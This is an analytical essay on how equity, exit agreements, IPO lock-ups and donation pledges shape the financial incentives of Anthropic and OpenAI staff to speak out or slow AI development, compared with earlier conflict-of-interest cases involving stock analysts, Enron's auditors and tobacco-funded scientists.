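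An employee who resigns normally keeps vested shares and forfeits only the unvested ones. Those can still be worth far more than the whole original grant, because unvested shares rise in price too. Suppose someone joined Anthropic in the autumn of 2024 with a $1 million grant, about 330,000 of today's shares, on the usual four-year schedule. If she resigned after two years, she would forfeit half of them. That half was worth $500,000 when she joined and $20 million at the price of 3 December 2026. If she stayed, about 6,900 more shares would vest each month, worth $830,000 at that price.

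She would keep the other $20 million, before tax. A colleague with a tenth as much equity would forfeit only $2 million, but might find it harder to leave because he would have less to live on. The amount a person would forfeit is therefore a poor measure of the financial pressure on them to stay.

Unvested RSUs made up more than a third of the average holding among Anthropic's staff, valued at the IPO price. Employees who left would lose these RSUs and any unvested options.

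Some companies have reduced what employees lose by leaving early. OpenAI cut the wait before new employees' equity begins to vest from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Musk's xAI made a similar change between those dates. An employee with a $4 million four-year grant who left after five months would keep about $417,000 with no waiting period, but nothing under the six-month rule.

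Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that OpenAI dropped its one-year vesting cliff so that new staff could take risks without fearing dismissal before they had received any equity. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, saw the change mainly as a way to compete with other AI companies for engineers. A new recruit who disagrees with a manager now has less to lose, but the change makes no difference to anyone who has already been there a year.

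Options can make leaving much more expensive, because many companies give former employees only about three months to exercise them. American tax law encourages this deadline, since incentive options lose their favourable treatment if the holder waits longer. Harriet, the imaginary engineer, would have to find about $2.6 million in cash. If she couldn't, she would lose options she had already earned, worth nearly ten times as much as the unvested RSUs she would forfeit. Some private companies give former employees several years to exercise their options. At a listed company, she could sell some of the shares to pay for the rest once any lock-up had ended.

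Retention bonuses make it more expensive to leave before a known date. In August 2025 OpenAI promised bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, to be paid over two years, The Verge reported at the time. The most sought-after researchers could expect several million dollars. An employee thinking of resigning would have had a reason to wait for each upcoming payment.

How much of this a person loses depends on where they go next. A rival that wants a researcher will often replace the equity she forfeits, as Meta's offers in 2025 did many times over, but a university, charity or government agency can't. Vesting therefore does little to stop people from moving between AI companies but strongly discourages them from leaving the industry, which someone who thinks the whole race is dangerous would be more likely to want to do.

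In September 2026, two months before Anthropic's IPO, a researcher named Coxon resigned from the company and warned publicly about its direction. He had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. If his equity had the usual one-year vesting cliff, he left with none.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The employer decides what an employee loses by objecting. Most American companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and dismissed employees forfeit unvested equity, as those who resign do. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He linked his dismissal partly to a memo he had sent the board about weak security, while the company said his security concerns were not the cause.

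Departing OpenAI employees risked losing even their vested equity, which ought to be safe from this kind of pressure. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the company had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising it for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, Piper wrote in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, which helps explain why the public had not heard of the practice before.

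Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). He said the equity he risked losing was about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million, which implies that the rest of the family's net worth was about $300,000.

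Kokotajlo's $1.7 million stake was tiny next to the co-founders' billions, but it was about as large a share of his wealth as the imaginary Harriet's stake was of hers. OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work he had already done, whereas an employee who forfeits unvested shares gives up pay for future work. Staying longer would not have reduced the risk, because he would have had more equity to lose.

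The day after the Vox article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for taking back equity and said that it embarrassed him. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (statement reprinted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

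Documents that Vox published a few days later made this harder to believe. A termination letter, signed by two senior executives, told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" vested units. Altman himself had signed the founding documents of the company that held employees' equity, and those documents gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel it. He may have signed without reading them closely, as chief executives often do with legal papers, but the power to take back equity was a substantial provision.

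When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach and told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned his units, but OpenAI was private and paid no dividends, so he might have waited many years to receive anything for them.

A court might well have refused to enforce the agreements, because a new contract usually has to give each side something and OpenAI was offering people equity that was already theirs. But the threat could work without a court. To refuse, a departing employee would have had to risk most of her savings on winning a lawsuit against a company with far more money, while signing meant giving up only her right to speak. So the agreements could have silenced many people even if, as Altman said, OpenAI never took anyone's equity.

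OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of the first article. It told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, and to release former staff from existing bans unless the ban was mutual. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity, but he had expected to lose it when he made his decision.

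### What has changed since 2024

Former OpenAI staff have since been able to sell equity in tender offers. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that some of Anthropic's past agreements with departing staff had also barred criticism, and wrote that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. The same month, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's contracts had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

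A California law, SB 53, has protected some AI workers since January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. They also may not use contracts to prevent such reports, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for making them.

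The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has less protection, and so does a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper instead of an official. The law also doesn't protect the unvested equity of people who resign in protest. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more workers.

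Anthropic's IPO also brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A court can order the company to give them their jobs back. An Anthropic employee who believed the company had misled investors about a model's safety could now rely on the act, but it would not cover an objection to a dangerous plan that the employee thought the company had described accurately.

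An IPO also gives employees a reason not to speak out that no contract mentions. Before Anthropic's IPO, The State of AI argued that the company's openness about danger had not hurt it, and had even helped its business, but would soon "acquire a price", because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors about risk. After Coxon resigned, the investor David Sacks, who has long accused Anthropic of exploiting safety fears, said that its IPO "must be paused" until someone had investigated the researcher's claims, as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) recounts. A delay would have made thousands of Coxon's former colleagues wait longer to sell their shares. An employee who objects in public now knows that doing so may cost friends money.

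### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and profit

Slowing the work could also reduce the value of vested shares. Anthropic warns buyers on the cover of its prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The directors may therefore accept a lower share price for the sake of safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

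Anthropic lost business by refusing to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, three months into the dispute, so the refusal evidently didn't ruin the value of employees' equity.

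Delaying a new model would be a larger sacrifice. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends heavily on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them. Anthropic has also committed about $750 billion to computing, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so a company that paused would have to keep paying for many of the computers it had stopped using.

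In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone. He thinks its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and on doing so before its rivals. He also thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as normal as possible to investors. If so, its leaders would give up more than the filing suggests. At the IPO's opening bell, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe.

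### What a 30% fall would cost

Suppose that Anthropic decided to delay its next models and the share price fell by 30%. The 30% is an assumption, chosen to show the scale of the sums:

| Person | Loss if the price falls 30% from $83 | Loss if it falls 30% from $121.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Median employee, if Hill's estimates are right | $3 million | $4.4 million |
| Average employee | $13 million | $19 million |
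| Co-founder with 240 million shares | $6.0 billion | $8.7 billion |

A 30% fall from $83 would bring the price to $58.10, slightly below what investors paid in May 2026. Most people who joined before then would still be far richer than they had expected when they took the job. They might still see the fall as a loss, since people tend to measure losses from the highest figure they have got used to.

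A short pause could lower Anthropic's value by 30% only if customers left for good or the company had to keep paying for idle computers. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, just delaying all its profits by one year would lower its value by about 9%. The delay would have to last nearly four years to lower it by 30%.

The table also assumes that the slowdown happens. An engineer with an average holding who argues for a delay at a staff meeting may raise its likelihood by one percentage point. Her expected loss is then 1% of $13 million, or $130,000, which is much less than she would lose by resigning. The co-founders face the most financial pressure against slowing down, because they can nearly decide the matter by themselves and each would expect to lose close to the full $6 billion.

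### How share prices have reacted to news about slowing AI

Chip makers' shares fell on 14 September 2026 after Amodei and the heads of other AI companies called for slower development. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports falls of 3.3% for Nvidia, 4% for AMD and about 5% for Micron and Sandisk. Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, also attributed the drop to Amodei's call. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time.

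A 4% fall is compatible with the 30% figure, because investors were reacting to talk of a slowdown and most of them probably doubted that one would follow. If the news raised their estimate of its likelihood by ten percentage points, a 4% fall implies that they expected a real slowdown to reduce these companies' value by about 40%. If it raised the estimate by 20 points, the implied loss is 20%. Chip makers would also lose more than model developers in an industry-wide slowdown, because they would lose orders while the developers saved money on computing.

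In early November, midterm voters backed limits on data centres, and AI shares fell again. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Limits on data centres would restrict every AI company, so the falls are some evidence that investors expect regulation to cost them money, though other news also affects whole indexes.

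Anthropic's own shares have reacted less predictably. They closed 17% above the IPO price on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers had had weeks to read about "existential risks to humanity" in the filing, and that morning Amodei had repeated his promise to pace development. Either buyers did not believe him or they did not think caution would cost them much.

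The shares then fell 24% from their first close to the low of the following week, during a general decline in technology stocks. They rose 15.9% on 30 November, while people were still debating proposals to slow some AI development, as AiSeek noted. On 3 December they reached a new high of $123.18. Investors that day were considering a statement by US agencies that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

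These swings are too large for anyone to isolate the effect of one safety decision from two weeks of prices. But the prices show that Anthropic's staff have already experienced a fall nearly as large as the one in the table, for reasons that had little to do with anything they decided.

### Wouldn't a disaster hurt the owners too?

Owners have a reason to be careful, because a serious accident could destroy the company and the value of their shares. That reason is strong when customers would notice a failure quickly. If a model leaks clients' data or deletes their files, the company will lose sales within weeks, and the people who built the model will lose money.

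The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion can release a model that will raise its value by 30% if all goes well. If it goes badly, the company will be worth nothing and other people will suffer $10 trillion of damage. Shareholders who care only about their own average financial result would accept up to a 23% chance of disaster. If the rise in the company's value were the only benefit, society as a whole should accept less than a 4% chance.

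People with most of their wealth in one company would be more cautious than that. An owner who has 90% of her wealth in these shares and values each doubling of her money equally would accept about a 9% chance of disaster. That is still more than twice the chance that would be acceptable for society. The gap would be smaller if the model also benefited its users, and larger if the disaster were worse.

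Insurance and lawsuits could in principle make the company pay for the harm. But Anthropic warns in the filing that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported, and a bankrupt company can't compensate its victims. Direct Message News notes that investors, unlike the public, chose to take the risk and can sell their shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about the dangers to everyone else. In the worst case, human extinction, shareholders would die along with everyone else, so owning equity gives them no extra reason to be cautious about that outcome.

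Timing further weakens the owners' reason for caution, because a successful release can lift the share price the same day, while its harm may take years to appear. The lock-up on Anthropic's ordinary staff ends by mid-May 2027, so an employee who sells her shares that summer keeps the gain from a model released in the spring and loses nothing on them if the model causes a disaster in 2029. She would share in the loss only if investors anticipated the danger before she sold. Having to hold shares for longer brings people's interests closer to the public's.

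Competition matters even to owners who never intend to sell their shares. If one of four equally capable companies stops, it loses customers to the other three, its shareholders lose money, and most of the danger remains. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. If a rule bound every company, each could keep its customers and save money on training, so its owners would lose much less. A shareholder can therefore consistently support a general slowdown and oppose her own company slowing down alone. Mowshowitz finds roughly this position in Anthropic's filing. The position is also convenient for shareholders, because they give up nothing if the general slowdown never happens.

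The OpenAI board removed Altman in November 2023 because it no longer trusted him. Staff were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Loyalty and alarm at how the board had behaved may have mattered to them as much as money. But if they had left, they would have continued much the same work at Microsoft, so the board would have slowed that work very little. Altman returned within days, and the directors who had cared most about safety eventually lost their seats. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that the board, by trying to make OpenAI safer, hurt its investors and left the company less safe.

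## Do shares already sold and promises to donate reduce the exposure?

The stakes may matter less than their size suggests. If Anthropic's share price fell 30% from its IPO level, the average employee would lose about $13 million on paper but still have $31 million, and might hardly care about the loss. Some staff at AI companies have also sold shares, so part of their wealth no longer depends on their employer, and Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth.

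### What a loss means to someone who is already rich

An extra $1,000 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, a rule that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738:

Satisfaction = log(wealth).

Under this rule, the effect of a change in wealth depends only on the ratio between a person's wealth before and after it. Halving $44 million, the average that Fore reported for Anthropic's staff, lowers utility by log 2, and so does halving $200,000. The richer person loses 220 times as much money, but each dollar matters 1/220 as much to her.

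Being rich does make a fixed sum less tempting. A $100,000 bonus would mean far less to someone with $44 million than to someone with $200,000. But a person whose wealth is nearly all in one company's shares doesn't face a fixed sum, because a given fall in the price always takes the same fraction of what she has. Money held elsewhere protects her much better. Suppose she has $44 million in total and the share price halves:

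| In company shares | Elsewhere | Wealth after the fall | Lost satisfaction, compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44 million | $0 | $22 million | 100% |
| $33 million | $11 million | $27.5 million | 68% |
| $22 million | $22 million | $33 million | 42% |
| $4.4 million | $39.6 million | $41.8 million | 7% |

Logarithmic utility may overstate how much the rich mind losing money. Someone left with $22 million can still live however she likes, while someone left with $100,000 may have to give up on buying a home. If satisfaction is −1 ÷ wealth instead, halving $44 million reduces it by only 1/220 as much as halving $200,000. If it is the square root of wealth, halving the larger fortune reduces it by about 15 times as much. The "already rich" argument therefore depends on how quickly extra money matters less to people as they get richer, which can't be worked out by arithmetic alone.

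The argument is most convincing for Anthropic's co-founders, who sold an average of $280 million of stock each in the IPO, so changes in the share price now need not affect how they live. But all these formulas leave out reasons to care about wealth other than one's own comfort.

Status is one reason more money may still matter to people who are already rich. If Anthropic's shares fall, its employees keep their places relative to one another but fall behind friends at OpenAI. Founders may also care about control, since they have less say over how AI develops if their company loses its lead. Some people have plans that could use almost any amount of money, such as starting a laboratory or ending a disease, so the second billion may be worth nearly as much to them as the first.

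### Anthropic's 2026 tender offer

Anthropic's staff had a chance to turn some of their shares into cash in early 2026. On 4 February Mascarenhas and Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 bil valuation*, reported that the company was arranging a sale for current and former employees. The offer opened later that month with room for up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

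Anthropic staff sold fewer shares in the company's tender offer than investors wanted to buy. Some investors could spend only part of the money they had set aside, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target* (2026), which attributes the shortfall to employees' optimism ahead of the IPO. Many employees therefore kept exposure they could have reduced, whereas about 75 people at OpenAI reduced theirs in October 2025 by selling the maximum of $30 million each.

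The price gave them a good reason to wait. The $350 billion valuation left out the money that new investors were putting in at the time, so it was equivalent to the $380 billion at which Anthropic's February funding round closed. In May, investors paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for the later split, when the company was worth $900 billion before their money arrived. The tender price was therefore roughly:

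$58.90 × 380 ÷ 900 ≈ $25 a share.

In mid-March, the private-share platform Hiive quoted the shares at about $511, according to the investor guide *Pre-IPO Private Market Access*. That is about $51 after the split, or twice the tender price. The quote was only indicative, and employees could not sell there without Anthropic's approval, but anyone who saw it had reason to think the tender undervalued the stock. Anthropic's annualised revenue was also growing fast, from $19 billion in March to more than $30 billion in April, according to Shopifreaks.

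Taxes gave some people another reason to keep their shares. In the United States, an employee who exercises incentive options and sells the shares immediately generally pays the higher tax rate for ordinary income, but can get the lower capital-gains rate by waiting at least a year. Someone who planned to donate shares would often do better to give them directly than to sell them, pay tax and donate the rest. An IPO was also expected within the year, so people who kept their shares no longer faced an indefinite wait for another chance to sell.

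The shortfall is therefore weak evidence about how much staff cared about money. People hoping for a higher price would have kept their shares, and so would people who had no use for the cash. Staff may also have differed widely. If the offer limited how much each person could sell, some may have wanted to sell more while others sold nothing. How much staff sell as the lock-ups end in 2027 will be better evidence, because they will be able to sell at the market price and will no longer be waiting for the IPO.

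Even if staff had sold the full $6 billion, they would have kept most of their exposure. The roughly 2.8 billion options and RSUs they held at the IPO would have been worth about $70 billion at $25 a share. Some of those awards were granted after the tender, but $6 billion was probably only about a tenth of what staff held.

The later rise in the share price increased employees' exposure by more than a modest sale reduced it. Suppose an employee had $20 million of vested shares in February and sold $2 million of them. By 3 December the remaining $18 million would have grown to about $88 million. A 10% change in the share price would have changed her wealth by $2 million before the sale and by $8.8 million in December. To keep her exposure at $2 million, she would have had to sell about four-fifths of her shares in February.

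### The co-founders' promise to give away 80%

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity in the company to philanthropy. At the IPO price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, as Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported. A co-founder with 240 million shares would keep 48 million:

| | Whole holding | After giving away 80% |
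|---|---|---|
| Value at $83 | $19.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Value at $121.04 | $29.0 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Loss if the price falls 30% from $83 | $6.0 billion | $1.2 billion |

If Hill's estimates are right, even the smaller holding, at $4.0 billion, is about 400 times what the median Anthropic employee has. The pledge also wouldn't make the co-founders' wealth much less concentrated. If the share price halved, what they kept would halve too, so under logarithmic utility their satisfaction would fall almost as much as if they had given nothing away. A promise to keep a fixed sum, say $100 million, and give away everything else would reduce their exposure much more, because their own wealth would be the same whether the shares doubled or halved.

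The co-founders have no legal obligation to keep their pledges to donate. Anthropic's IPO filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the timing, amounts and recipients are still undecided (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Until a co-founder transfers the shares, any gain or loss on them legally belongs to that co-founder.

There are still reasons to expect them to give. They made the promise publicly and repeated it in the filing, so breaking it would be humiliating. Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car ride discussing which charities could do the most good. He told this story after he became rich, but if it is accurate, they were interested in giving long before they had billions. The record of other technology executives is less encouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard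 that few of them have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds. They were worth about $380 million at the IPO price, but they amount to only about 2% of the shares he would have to give to fulfil the pledge. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that he keeps the votes on these shares through agreements that the charities cannot revoke.

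The co-founders would lose little control of the company by fulfilling the pledge. In a January 2026 essay that Fore quotes, Amodei wrote that those leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". But a co-founder who gave away 98% of their shares could still help decide how to vote the founders' special share, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The main check on that power is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the board.

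Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic and founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of global health and AI safety work. In 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, their spokesperson told the New York Times. Unlike a pledge, a completed transfer leaves the donor nothing to gain from the shares.

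### Why a donor may still want a high share price

A donor who has given up any personal gain may still want the shares to rise, because her causes would then receive more. A 10% fall from the IPO price would reduce the co-founders' planned donations by about $11 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to charity since 2014. Someone who believes that donations save lives could think that a costly delay to a new model would also mean fewer lives saved.

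Anthropic's gift matching makes this effect larger for its staff. About half of them take part in the scheme, Canelakes reports. For every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, the company adds three, and newer employees get one for one. Suppose a longer-serving employee has 120,000 shares, worth about $10 million at the IPO price, and pledges half:

| | No pledge | Half pledged, matched three for one |
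|---|---|---|
| Shares she keeps | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Shares for her causes | 0 | 240,000 |
| Her own loss if the price falls 10% | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Her causes' loss if the price falls 10% | $0 | $2.0 million |

The pledge cuts her own potential loss from $1 million to $500,000, but her causes now stand to lose $2 million. If she cares a quarter as much about a dollar for them as about a dollar for herself, the two losses together matter as much to her as losing $1 million would have without the pledge. If she cares more than that, the pledge has given her a stronger interest in the share price.

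Other shareholders bear the cost of the match because it increases the number of shares. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had disclosed a related non-cash expense to prospective investors before the IPO.

The value of Anthropic's own charitable fund depends even more on the company's growth. The fund starts with 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If the value rose by 50% and the board added the full 2%, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its holding would be worth 2.1 times as much as before. An employee who hopes the fund will help workers displaced by AI therefore has another reason to want Anthropic to grow.

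An extra dollar can matter less as the total grows, whether it is kept or given to charity, but the decline is probably slower for charity. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, could reach a great many more people before an extra dollar did much less good. One practical limit is that recipients need mobile phones, so GiveDirectly has spent part of 2026 arranging to supply more. Research charities may find it harder to grow, because they need skilled people as well as money.

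A shareholder who plans to donate mainly to AI safety has less reason to want a high share price regardless of the danger. A reckless release that raised the value of her shares would also worsen the problem she hopes her donations will help solve. She could still persuade herself that the extra money for safety research was worth the added danger, and this may be easier to believe than an argument for making herself richer, because it doesn't feel selfish.

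The donations could also give people outside the company a financial interest in its success. Transformer expects much of the money to go to nonprofits connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and also supports work on AI safety. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's online forum, considers what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it. Such a group might hesitate to criticise the company for fear of offending donors, and it would also lose money if its criticism lowered the share price. A charity can end its direct exposure by selling donated shares once it is allowed to. But donor-advised funds have no yearly payout requirement, so shares could stay in them for years while groups hoping for grants continued to benefit from a higher price.

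## How much did people stand to gain in earlier cases where money swayed an industry's judgment?

Some older conflicts between money and judgment left much better records than a charity staying quiet to please a donor, because courts and regulators obtained the emails and pay files. An earlier case is useful for comparison with AI companies if a court, regulator or peer-reviewed study found that someone's professional judgment was compromised, and if the record shows what individuals stood to gain.

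Few famous cases have full evidence of both each person's financial gain and its effect on their judgment. In some, investigators documented payments to a firm or a family but not to each person in it. In others, a study showed that people had a financial reason to judge badly, but not that they judged badly because of the money.

The first condition also leaves out everyone who had as much at stake and still gave honest advice, so these cases can suggest how much money has been enough to sway someone, but not how often that much money does.

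An AI researcher with a large equity stake is an employee, a part-owner and an expert whose opinion governments and the public rely on. In earlier scandals, different people usually filled these roles, and some stood to gain far more than others.

### Experts whose opinions others relied on

Stock analysts tell investors which shares to buy. Around 2000, many of the best-paid analysts worked for investment banks that also earned fees from the companies the analysts rated, often for helping those companies sell new shares. A bank could lose a client if its analyst gave that company a bad rating.

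Jack Grubman rated telecommunications companies at Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, later sued him, and the SEC's *Complaint* gives both his pay and the fees his bank earned from the companies he covered:

| Year | Grubman's pay | Bank's fees from companies he covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | over $22 million | $359 million |
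| 2000 | over $20.2 million | $331 million |
| 2001 | over $6.5 million | $101 million |

His pay was between 6% and 6.5% of the fees each year, and when the fees fell, his pay fell by about two-thirds. The bank's retail brokers, many of whom complained that his advice had cost their clients money, ranked him last among its analysts in 2000 and 2001, but its investment bankers ranked him first in 2000. When he left in August 2002, he received a package worth about $19.5 million, which brought his total since the start of 1999 to more than $67.5 million.

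The emails in the case show that Grubman did not believe some of his own ratings. In April 2001, after one telecommunications company went bankrupt, he wrote that six others "must not remain buys". The head of investment banking told him that downgrading them would anger the companies and hurt the bank's business. Grubman kept recommending all six for at least two more months, and two of them until November.

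One of the six was Focal Communications. On 21 February 2001, Grubman's team advised investors to buy its shares and set a target price of $30, about twice the market price. The same day, Grubman told two bankers that the proper rating was "underperform" and called the company a pig. Focal had paid the bank a total of about $11.8 million in fees. If Grubman received 6% of that, Focal would account for about $700,000 of his pay, though the bank may not have rewarded him evenly for each client. He probably stood to gain far less from one dishonest rating than his total income suggests.

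Grubman may also have had a motive other than money. In November 1999 he raised AT&T to a "buy" after asking Citigroup's co-chief executive, Sanford Weill, to help get Grubman's children into a selective nursery school. Weill sat on AT&T's board and had asked Grubman to take a fresh look at the company. Grubman told someone privately that he had raised the rating to get the school places, but later said publicly that he had made the story up. The bank later earned $63 million from an AT&T share sale, and Citigroup pledged $1 million to the school.

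In April 2003 the SEC (2003) and other regulators announced that Grubman would pay $15 million and leave the securities industry permanently. They found that he had published fraudulent research, a finding he neither admitted nor denied. The payment was 22% of what he had received, before tax, since 1999.

Henry Blodget, who led internet research at Merrill Lynch, settled on the same day. His pay is less certain. Investment Executive's *Merrill Lynch analyst accepts buyout* reported a package of more than $5 million for 2000, while Indymedia UK's *Merrill Lynch to Pay $100 Million to Settle Analyst Charges* (2002), a copy of a New York Times article, gives $12 million for that year. The *Consolidated and Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed by investors who sued the bank, gives the $12 million for 2001, adds a $2 million payment when he left that November, and mentions estimates as high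 as $20 million a year. The investors had a reason to make him look greedy, so $5 million to $12 million a year is a safer range.

In an October 2000 email, Blodget called the internet company InfoSpace a "piece of junk" while Merrill Lynch gave it the highest possible rating, according to the SEC's *Complaint* against him. When he began rating GoTo.com, a client asked what was interesting about the company apart from banking fees, and he replied "nothin". He estimated that his group had worked on deals that brought Merrill Lynch about $115 million in a year, and the bank considered such work when it set analysts' pay.

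The SEC (2003) announced that Blodget would pay $4 million, half as a penalty and half as a return of improper gains, and accept a permanent ban. He too neither admitted nor denied the findings. The banks paid much more. The SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2003) records $894 million in penalties and returned gains from ten firms and the two analysts. The analysts together paid about 2% of that total.

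Both analysts at times privately held a fairly accurate view and published a rosier one, which regulators could prove by comparing the analysts' emails with their reports. If a large bonus had made the analysts sincerely optimistic, the emails and reports would have agreed, and the regulators would have had a much weaker case.

Auditors face a similar conflict, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, a Texas energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and losses. Andersen had to judge whether the accounts gave investors a fair picture, and it approved them.

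Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) recounts that an inquiry by Enron's board traced $5.7 million in fees to work on the partnerships. In February 2001 Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email, they thought its fees could one day reach $100 million a year.

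Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so the firm could have given up Enron's $52 million in fees without much trouble. Losing Enron would have been much harder for David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, whose career centred on it. Andersen's partners shared the firm's profits, and a partner's standing and income depended heavily on the business they brought in and kept. There is no reliable public figure for how much of Duncan's income depended on Enron.

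The board's inquiry concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities. C.E. Andrews, a managing partner at the firm, called the report an attempt to shift blame away from Enron's leaders. His doubt about the inquiry's independence was reasonable, but in 2008 the SEC reached a similar conclusion about Duncan, saying he had recklessly approved false audit reports. Duncan accepted a ban on auditing listed companies without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

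Andersen's partners lost far more than they could have gained from one client. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later, but by then Andersen had collapsed, and the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* says 28,000 people lost their jobs there. The firm's reputation was worth much more to the partners than Enron's fees, but the partner closest to the client still approved the accounts.

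The tobacco industry paid some outside experts small sums to dispute the evidence on second-hand smoke. Industry documents released in 1998 showed that 13 scientists had received $156,000 in total, an average of $12,000 each, for writing letters and articles in the early 1990s. The biostatistician Nathan Mantel received $10,000 for one letter to a medical journal. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the main American cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke.

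Some scientists received more. R.J. Reynolds paid the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, about $585,000 over roughly a decade, largely to help choose which medical research the company would fund. Much of that research had little to do with smoking, and no court found that the payments changed his scientific views.

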